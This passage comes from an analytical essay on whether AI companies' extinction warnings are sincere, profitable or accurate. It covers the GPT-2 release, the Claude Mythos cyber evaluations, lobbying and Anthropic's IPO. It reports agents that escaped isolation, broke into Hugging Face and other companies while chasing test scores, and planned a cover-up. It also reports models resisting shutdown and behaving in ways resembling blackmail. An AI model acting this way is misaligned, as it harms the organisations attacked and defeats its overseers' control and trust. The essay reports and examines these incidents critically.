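| AI's makers cannot reliably control it | March 2023 | None planned; the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 | Agents left a test environment and attacked another company | Borne out |
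| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years | May 2025 | Employment of young workers in exposed jobs | A gap of 19 per cent, with its cause in dispute | Cannot yet be tested |
| AI is starting to speed up its own development | September 2026 | Anthropic's measurements of its own pace | No sustained doubling | Cannot yet be tested |

### GPT-2, the false alarm

People who distrust AI companies' warnings often bring up GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model, which could write coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce abusive posts and spam.

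OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was milder than people tend to remember, and it was not about extinction. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and expected that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and that users needed a few attempts to get a good sample.

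The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought OpenAI's release strategy for GPT-2 could have been much better. EFF agreed that the dangers of automated text deserved debate, but objected to hinting at them without evidence. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) makes a case for releasing the model but leaves open whether OpenAI should have done so.

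OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the largest after nine months. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the next largest, which scored 6.72. Another group showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

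OpenAI's warning was therefore premature for GPT-2, but it was better as a prediction of what would follow. In August 2019 OpenAI predicted that the issues with large models would grow over time. By March 2023 Gebru, Bender and their colleagues, who are critics of AI hype, counted "the explosion of synthetic media" among the harms already taking place, which is roughly what OpenAI had warned of four years earlier.

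Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later helped found Anthropic. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Clark stands by the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model too.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave selected partners access so they could repair important software. The announcement is an unusually good test of the charge of hype because people with no stake in Anthropic could check the company's claims.

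The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran two kinds of test. One was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

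AISI also built a simulated company network. A full takeover, starting with reconnaissance, requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes later tests in which Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it had previously failed to do.

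These networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked some common security tools, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers the public evidence. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, since an attacker has to do both. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. The uncertainty is large, but the whole 90 per cent interval, from 3 to 13 months, is ahead of the trend.

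Epoch found the evidence on finding flaws harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to 100 million dollars' worth of access to the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, had already used several AI tools to search it for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. His experience is a fair objection to the claim that Mythos transformed the search for flaws, but it is weaker evidence about how well Mythos exploits them, where Epoch found the large advance.

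Some sceptics observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. Epoch attributes the apparent tie partly to results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The lack of a catastrophe counts against anyone who predicted one, but it doesn't show that the models are weak.

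Emily Bender's complaint in May 2026 about "unsubstantiated claims of power", which Tech Policy Lab repeated, is hard to sustain here. Anthropic's claim about its model's ability to exploit flaws had substantial support, some of it from AISI, a government institute that does not sell the model. The speed of progress also surprised AISI. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though it is unclear whether they mark a new trend.

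### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. A lack of skills has so far kept untrained people from making a weapon, so the danger depends on whether AI can give them those skills.

Tests of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work appear to conflict. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those who had only the internet. But in a randomised trial with 153 novices, published in 2026, 5.2 per cent of those who used AI completed their assigned laboratory work, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who didn't.

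Both results can be correct, because a beginner may follow sound instructions and still spoil the work through clumsiness. If so, the people who inferred a danger from the quality of a model's answers overlooked how hard it is to carry out the instructions. That would be the kind of exaggeration Narayanan and Kapoor described when they complained about exams.

The trial is less reassuring than its percentages make it seem. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly four people succeeded with AI and five without. With so few successes, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models also dated from mid-2025, and AISI had found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with suitable help. So the trial is evidence against Amodei's timetable, but it doesn't show how much a 2026 model could help a novice, let alone a trained biologist.

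### Agents outside their instructions

The pause letter said in 2023 that not even the makers of AI systems could reliably control them. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to control its own agents. The roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a group of about 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate. According to Singal, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

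Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known case in which a system of AI agents designed and carried out such an attack on its own. Its author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that the agents were after the answers to their test. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, investigated and concluded in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored; nobody had asked them to do either.

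More cases followed. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic's agents had broken into four other companies and Meta's into one. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry, but insisted that their activity there was benign.

Seymour denies that the Hugging Face attack was a rebellion. As Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his view, OpenAI had given the models tools to act online and relaxed their safety restrictions to find out what they could do, and the programs then did what they had been set up to do. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* similarly blames poor security. It argues that AI has no mind and cannot decide anything, and that the agents were imitating hacker games, but it still calls the breach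 "extremely bad".

They are right that nothing in the incident requires a machine with a will, and that a test with relaxed restrictions is a poor guide to how often an ordinary chatbot would misbehave. But OpenAI did not set up the agents to attack Hugging Face. It gave them a task, and they tried to succeed at it in a way that the company neither intended nor noticed. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted a description of the incident as a "textbook-perfect example of an AI pursuing task-success-based goals in unintended ways". Bostrom's followers had predicted this behaviour, and it occurred without the inner life that Seymour says the prediction requires.

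The agents also planned a cover-up, according to The Nation. Seymour had included concealment among the things a misaligned machine would do in Bostrom's story. The agents may have been copying texts in which hackers hide their tracks, but knowing where the behaviour came from would not make them easier to catch.

So the incident is good evidence that companies cannot reliably control their systems, but much weaker evidence that humanity will lose control of civilisation. The agents did not display superhuman intelligence, and they left behind tens of thousands of messages about what they had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", but it is hard to know how anyone could measure that, since no such takeover has happened.

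### Jobs and self-improvement

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published the most relevant figures in August 2026. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they were not reporting job losses on the scale Amodei described.

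The dispute is about the cause of the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either might have hurt young programmers more than young nurses. Even if AI caused the whole gap, 19 per cent is far below half. But Amodei's period runs until 2030, so it is too early to call him wrong.

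The evidence on recursive self-improvement comes mostly from AI companies. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures come from ratings by its own models. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These findings are compatible, because a company can automate a quarter of its work and still have to wait for computing power, or for people to decide which experiments are worth running. Automating work is therefore not enough for recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote only that such improvement was starting to happen. That claim is consistent with the figures, but slow early progress could hardly refute it. To test it, an outsider would need several years of data on the pace of progress, collected independently of the companies.

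### What the critics got wrong

Some of the critics' testable claims about AI have failed badly. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller, another computational linguist, asked GPT-2 to complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". It could not do so reliably, and they argued that the problem was beyond any language model trained only on text. Within months GPT-3, which was also trained only on text, was adding two-digit numbers.

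QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematical problems, by September 2026, up from about 5 per cent for the best model in July 2025. Bender and Koller could reply that current models have additional training and are no longer pure language models. That may save their claim about models trained on text alone, but the claim would still have been a poor guide to what AI companies would be able to build.

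Results on longer tasks are similar. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring beyond 16 hours. Mark Alfano wrote in 2023 that automating all jobs was not in the cards, when the system he was considering could do a few minutes' work. He may still be right, but he would need reasons other than the limits of that system.

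Some critics kept describing AI the same way after its results had changed. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes Cory Doctorow calling AI "just a word guessing program" and the writer Tyler Austin Harper saying that language models cannot and will not understand anything. Doctorow's phrase fairly summarizes how a language model produces text, and Harper may be right about understanding. But it is a mistake to infer from either claim that the models will not be able to do much, just as it would be a mistake to judge how difficult a piece someone can play on a piano from the fact that it only makes hammers hit strings.

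An article in the British magazine Prospect expresses the doubt more carefully. It contrasts the vague aim of AGI with what it presents as AI's real successes, models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That generalisation would have been reasonable a few years ago, but Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, completed a network attack that no model had completed before.

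Narayanan and Kapoor's record is better. They wrote in 2023 that new abilities and risks would come from connecting language models to other software and to the real world, which is a good description of the agents that caused trouble in 2026. They were also right to prioritize security. But they said the security risks that mattered did not depend on more capable models, and the risks that alarmed governments in 2026 did depend on them. Their doubts about containment were partly right. Anthropic managed to restrict Mythos, but OpenAI soon launched a model that came close to it on many tests.

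Their distrust of benchmarks is also still useful. Epoch had to correct FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems, and METR's measure counts a model as capable of a task that it fails half the time. Seymour also questions OpenAI's announcement that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to Internazionale, he objects that the agents built on results by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, that nobody had peer-reviewed the work, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still considered the problem unsolved. Those are good reasons to wait before accepting this proof, but they don't affect the other results.

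### Extinction

None of this evidence shows whether AI will kill everyone. Gary Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon, but he also called Coxon's account of the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him and also objects to putting a probability on extinction, arguing that nobody has a method for calculating such numbers and that most of the insiders who offer them know very little about the fields, such as biology, from which the disaster would supposedly come.

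The objection is fair against anyone who presents Hubinger's 10 per cent as a measurement. But it doesn't show that the true risk is low, since someone ignorant of biology could underestimate a danger as easily as overestimate it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is no standard argument for doom they can respond to. They have an interest in the question because they work at Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Still, a person who expects catastrophe whether models behave well or badly learns nothing from how they behave.

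People can test some of the steps in the scenarios these warnings describe. If AI agents cannot get past a competent human defender, the scenario in which they take over the internet becomes less plausible. AISI's tests did not include such a defender, but the institute plans to run new tests on networks with active monitoring and real-time response.

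## Whether the warnings profit AI companies

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collect other critics' claims about how doom warnings benefit AI companies. According to these critics, talk of extinction makes a company's technology look sophisticated, encourages investment, helps with recruitment and steers regulation in a direction the company likes. Bristow and colleagues do not measure any of these effects. They add that well-meaning academics may unintentionally serve corporate interests when they discuss extinction, but they cite only one source for this and withhold its name because the subject is sensitive.

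Warnings about AI may bring AI companies little or no benefit, even if the idea that they profit sounds plausible. If investors, customers or governments reward warnings, there should be some sign of it in prices, sales or laws, though most of those signs could also have a more ordinary explanation.

### Investors

Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages became the subject of *The Big Short*, called the industry's proposed slowdown self-serving on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay. Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI* lists his four reasons:

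- Chatbots will not become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down.
- Competitors are catching up fast, and a slowdown favours the companies in front.
- A company about to sell shares needs publicity, and claiming to be dangerously powerful provides it.
- If development slows for reasons the companies cannot control, they can present the delay as a choice.

Burry's point about publicity suggests that a company should want to sell its shares when fear of its technology is highest. Anthropic did so, but OpenAI held off. Altman said the focus on safety made 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. Burry thinks OpenAI is passing off an unwanted delay as responsibility. He may be right, but his account would fit whatever the two companies did, so their choices are little evidence for it.

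Burry also has a financial interest. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic’s IPO Filing Changes Nothing* reports that in September he held put options, which gain value when a share price falls, as a bet on an AI downturn. By late October he agreed that the technology was improving and said his bet was based on debt and overspending. None of this makes him wrong, but anyone who dismisses Amodei's warning because Amodei owns shares should be equally suspicious of Burry's reassurance.

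If investors reward danger, a company's share price should rise after a warning by more than the news about its models can explain. Economists test this with an event study, which compares a share's movement just after an announcement with the movement of the whole market. Nobody could run an ordinary event study on OpenAI or Anthropic before 19 November 2026, because neither had publicly traded shares. Anthropic's listing makes one possible, and Amodei published a warning to study eleven days later, in his second essay on pacing. The test would not be clean, because he also used the essay to announce a delayed training run, which shareholders might dislike for ordinary commercial reasons.

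Anthropic's share sale is weak evidence on whether the warnings profit AI companies. Its prospectus, public since 26 October, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors still bought the shares at 83 dollars each, above the company's projected range of 70 to 78 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The shares closed 17 per cent higher on their first day, while American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). But Anthropic's revenue had also grown thirteenfold, from 2.5 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2025 to 33.2 billion in the same months of 2026. That growth alone might have led investors to pay a high price, even if they had never heard of AI extinction.

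Anthropic's prospectus isn't much of an advertisement either. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* points out that any company that wants to sell shares on Wall Street has to disclose its risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, who says that long lists are common. Anthropic's is still extreme, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The second longest, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Those aren't expected to end humanity, so a company can evidently fill most of that space with other risks.

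Lawyers also have a reason to include every danger they can think of, because a shareholder who loses money may sue over a risk the company hid but is unlikely to sue over one it overstated. The warning in the prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe.

Some details in Anthropic's S-1 filing would put an investor off. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company says it could lose sight of its own operations as Claude does more of the work, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The company also tells investors that an accident at any leading AI company could damage its business. An investor may well take a warning that the product could threaten humanity as a sign of its power, but the warning about insurance is harder to read that way.

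### Customers and recruits

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, says the warnings are part of the sales pitch for AI, whether or not anyone intends it. Serazio thinks customers will assume that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can handle their work emails.

Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt this. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In the commercials he describes, AI organises a book club and writes a child's fan letter. If fear sold subscriptions, the companies would presumably use it in their advertising. Serazio could reply that they don't need to, since newspapers print the warnings for free. But he also calls AI deeply unpopular, and more bad news seems unlikely to win over people who already dislike it.

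The columnist Parmy Olson suggests a different mechanism. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, she cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that people, especially educated or sceptical people, were more persuaded by an argument when the speaker admitted its weaknesses. A company that confesses to a danger may seem honest about everything else. This probably works for modest faults, such as a car salesman admitting that a car is slow, but not for serious ones, such as admitting that it is unsafe.

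Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report which says that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. He means to show how absurd the AI companies' behaviour is, but the example also counts against the view that the behaviour is good marketing, since Ford would sell fewer trucks.

A warning that a truck may catch fire reveals nothing about how much it can tow, but a model that can break into computer networks can also find the holes in its owner's network. Warnings about what a model can do may therefore attract customers, as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos probably did. Warnings that a model may be hard to control are unlikely to, because no business wants to hire an agent that ignores its limits. Yet Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that AI models, including its own, have resisted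 being shut down and behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that four of its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have disclosed as little of this as the law allowed.

Sales figures can't show whether the warnings profit Anthropic, because its customers can test the models themselves. Five customers provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and 250 were spending more than 10 million dollars a year, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*. Customers spending that much can have engineers try a model for a week, and will learn more from that than from warnings about extinction.

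Anthropic's caution has also lost it a customer. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The prospectus says that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The dispute was over uses of AI that already exist, so it doesn't show how much money a company loses by talking about extinction, but it does show that a reputation for worrying about AI can cost a company money.

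There is slightly better evidence that warnings help companies recruit. If a reputation for taking danger seriously attracts staff, people should move to the companies that have it. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks hiring, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. That fits the theory, but the engineers may also have wanted shares in a younger, faster-growing company. Warnings can also drive staff away, as they did Coxon, who believed them and resigned.

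### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described in the magazine *Regulation* how a moral campaign and a private interest can support the same law. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors one day a week. Politicians can use the Baptists' moral argument to justify voting for the law while accepting money from the bootleggers.

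The model doesn't require a conspiracy, since the two groups never have to meet, and the Baptists may still be right about drink. The bootlegger cares how the law is written. He wants the state to ban legal sales on Sunday, but would hate a law that sent more police after illegal sellers.

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and free software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and gives the example of banking, where reform after the 2008 crisis was meant to fix the problem of banks that were too big to fail but left them bigger. The model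 also applies to people who oppose regulation, since an investor in start-ups gains if there are no such rules, even if he sincerely believes in the freedom to build.

In October 2025 David Sacks, another venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*.

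Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company and Amodei published a rebuttal. Nolan (2025) covers both in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei said that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted small companies.

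### Who backed which bill

If Sacks and Andreessen are right, the companies that warn loudest should support strict laws, and those laws should cost small companies more than large ones. Public letters by the companies, and reports in the Financial Times and TechCrunch, give this record for four American measures:

| Measure | What it would do | Backed by | Opposed by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
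| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Require safety plans and audits for models that cost over 100 million dollars to train, with liability for disasters | Hinton, Bengio, Musk; Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Vetoed by the governor |
| Federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Stop states from regulating AI for ten years | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft; Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic; many state attorneys general | Struck out by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
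| California's SB 53 (2025) | Make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta, trade groups | Became law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Impose similar duties in New York | Anthropic and OpenAI, in its final form | Andreessen Horowitz, and a political fund that it helped to finance | Became law |

OpenAI does not appear to have been trying to keep rivals out with strict rules, since it has repeatedly opposed such rules. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, and signed the extinction statement two weeks later. The next month, Time magazine revealed that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. The company later opposed SB 1047, the toughest American bill on extreme risks to reach a governor's desk. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval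 before a company released a model would be "disastrous".

Some critics whom Bristow and colleagues cite make a different charge, which fits OpenAI better. They say that warning about remote dangers lets a company appear to ask for regulation while avoiding regulation of what it sells today. On this view, the company benefits from facing few rules, and small rivals benefit equally.

Anthropic has supported laws that bind it, but fairly mild ones. In 2024 it asked California to remove from SB 1047 a new state agency and the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed outright, is milder. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the penalty for a violation is at most $1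 million. Anthropic earned $1 million roughly every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026, so it can easily afford to comply. But the revenue threshold spares the start-ups that Sacks said he wanted to protect.

Sacks also overstated one company's influence on state AI legislation. Legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in the states in 2025, many of them on issues with little connection to extinction, such as deepfakes and automated hiring.

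But an exemption doesn't always protect small companies. Many start-ups build on models that Meta and others release for anyone to use. If SB 1047 had made Meta liable for what strangers did with its models, Meta might have stopped releasing them, and exempt start-ups would have lost the models they relied on. This was a serious reason for investors in start-ups to oppose the bill, even with its threshold of 100 million dollars.

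The companies have also funded opposite sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The warnings may be meant to win protective rules, but much of the industry is spending heavily to defeat such rules.

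The slowdown proposed in 2026 raises the suspicion again in a more serious form, because competitors would agree on how fast to improve their products, and antitrust law normally forbids such agreements. Tom's Guide cites Alvaro Bedoya, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, who objects to any arrangement that lets large AI companies coordinate and keep cheaper competitors out. If every company had to improve at the same limited rate, the leader would stay ahead, which is what Burry says the leading companies want.

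As with the bootleggers, though, who gains depends on the details. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If that applied only to models ahead of everything else on the market, a rival three months behind could catch up while the leader waited. A general cap on progress would instead help the leader stay ahead. Bedoya's worry is therefore a good reason to read any agreement closely, but he cannot know whether it would protect Anthropic until the text exists.

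### Advising governments

Executives who describe a danger that few others understand may become the experts governments consult about it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that this has happened. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions. He found no mention of societal collapse among the AI risks in a 2016 American government document or a 2021 European Commission document. In a September 2023 speech, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that the companies had drawn up in the United States, and within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

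The statement probably influenced her choice of words. Its influence on the law is less clear. The final AI Act gave the developers of the largest general-purpose models more work by requiring them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a duty that was not in the Commission's 2021 draft. ChatGPT's success was part of the reason for the change, and fear of extreme risks probably was too.

Executives who give no warnings also get access to government. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both argued against a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, yet Meta and Nvidia were among the AI companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump at the White House on 29 September, NDTV Profit reported. Sacks became a presidential adviser without warning of doom. Governments seem to consult whoever builds the technology, or whoever they like. Warnings may still change what officials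 and companies discuss, and an official who believes that only AI companies can control AI will be slow to overrule them.

### The contrast with tobacco and nuclear power

Kayser-Bril argues mainly from history. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the evidence directly, and other industries later copied them. Companies that run nuclear reactors also played down the dangers, even though they have had real catastrophes to explain. No industry before AI had tried saying that its products might end civilisation, and Kayser-Bril concludes that AI executives say it because it works. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how effective the story was and kept telling it than that they plotted it.

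The contrast does show that AI companies are not following the usual plan, but the harms also differ. Smokers were already dying in the 1950s, and a cigarette company that admitted why would have given their families evidence for a lawsuit. Nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. When injured people sue technology companies, the companies behave much as the tobacco companies did. Kayser-Bril himself reports that when Meta and YouTube were accused of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak.

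Public warnings may now carry a growing legal risk for AI companies. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Anyone can already quote the fears Anthropic has published, whereas cigarette companies' private memos became damaging evidence only after they came out in court.

AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in that some of their founders entered the business because they feared the technology. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI and with no chatbot to promote, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety. These founders may simply be repeating warnings they gave before there was any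 money in it, though executives can sincerely hold an opinion for years and still learn to use it to promote their companies.

### What the warners have given up

Some of the people who warn have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Yoshua Bengio is a professor in Montreal who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI. LawZero depends on donors, who may give more when they are alarmed, but Bengio could have earned far more by working for an AI company. Coxon gave up unvested shares ten weeks before Anthropic sold stock at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

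These three are weak evidence in the executives' favor, though, because Yandle's model assumes some sincere Baptists, and the bootleggers benefit from that sincerity.

The companies have given up time and revenue, which is more telling because a company that saw danger purely as a selling point would release a risky model and advertise the danger. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another of its agents got past a security filter on 20 September, OpenAI paused training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, it then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within what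 it was allowed to do.

Even so, the companies could have made all of these decisions without fearing human extinction. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and selling a model known to exceed its instructions would have risked more break-ins and lawsuits. Carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes for similar reasons. Burry would add that a company with an unfinished product has good reason to describe a delay as caution. The pauses are good evidence that the companies take some of the dangers seriously, especially those that could cost them money.

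Anthropic dropped a larger promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous models. The policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after the policy change.

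One honest argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may only hand the lead to a careless one, but that was equally true when Anthropic made the original promise. On the day the company went public, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business or political pressure, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An investor who remembered February had reason to wonder how long the new promise would last. The prospectus, as Mills points out, says that Anthropic's success depends on having the most capable models and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety work.

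### Insincere, profitable and false

Critics who call a warning marketing may mean that the person giving it doesn't believe it, that it makes money, or that it is untrue. Suppose a man who sells flood barriers tells a riverside town that the river will rise this winter. If it does, his warning was correct, even if he expected a dry winter and only wanted to frighten people into buying. If he studied the rainfall records carefully and the river stays low, he was sincere but wrong. In either case he may have sold many barriers, or none because the town could not afford them. The town would have to check his private letters to learn what he believed, his accounts to learn what he earned, and the river to learn whether he was right.

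Newport tries to settle by argument whether the warnings are sincere. If the companies really believe that their products may cause disaster, he says, the only moral response is to stop building them and do everything possible to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, they are enriching shareholders by making millions of people anxious. They behave badly either way, so he may have a sound moral complaint, but he hasn't shown that the warnings are insincere, because people often fail to do what their beliefs require. Amodei, in any case, believes that others will build dangerous AI anyway and that it is better to have a careful company in front, a position that does not easily fit Newport's dilemma. That belief is very convenient for the head of an AI company, but people often sincerely believe convenient things.

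A financial interest does matter to how much weight a warning deserves. In the language of probability, hearing a warning should change the odds of danger by the ratio

P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger).

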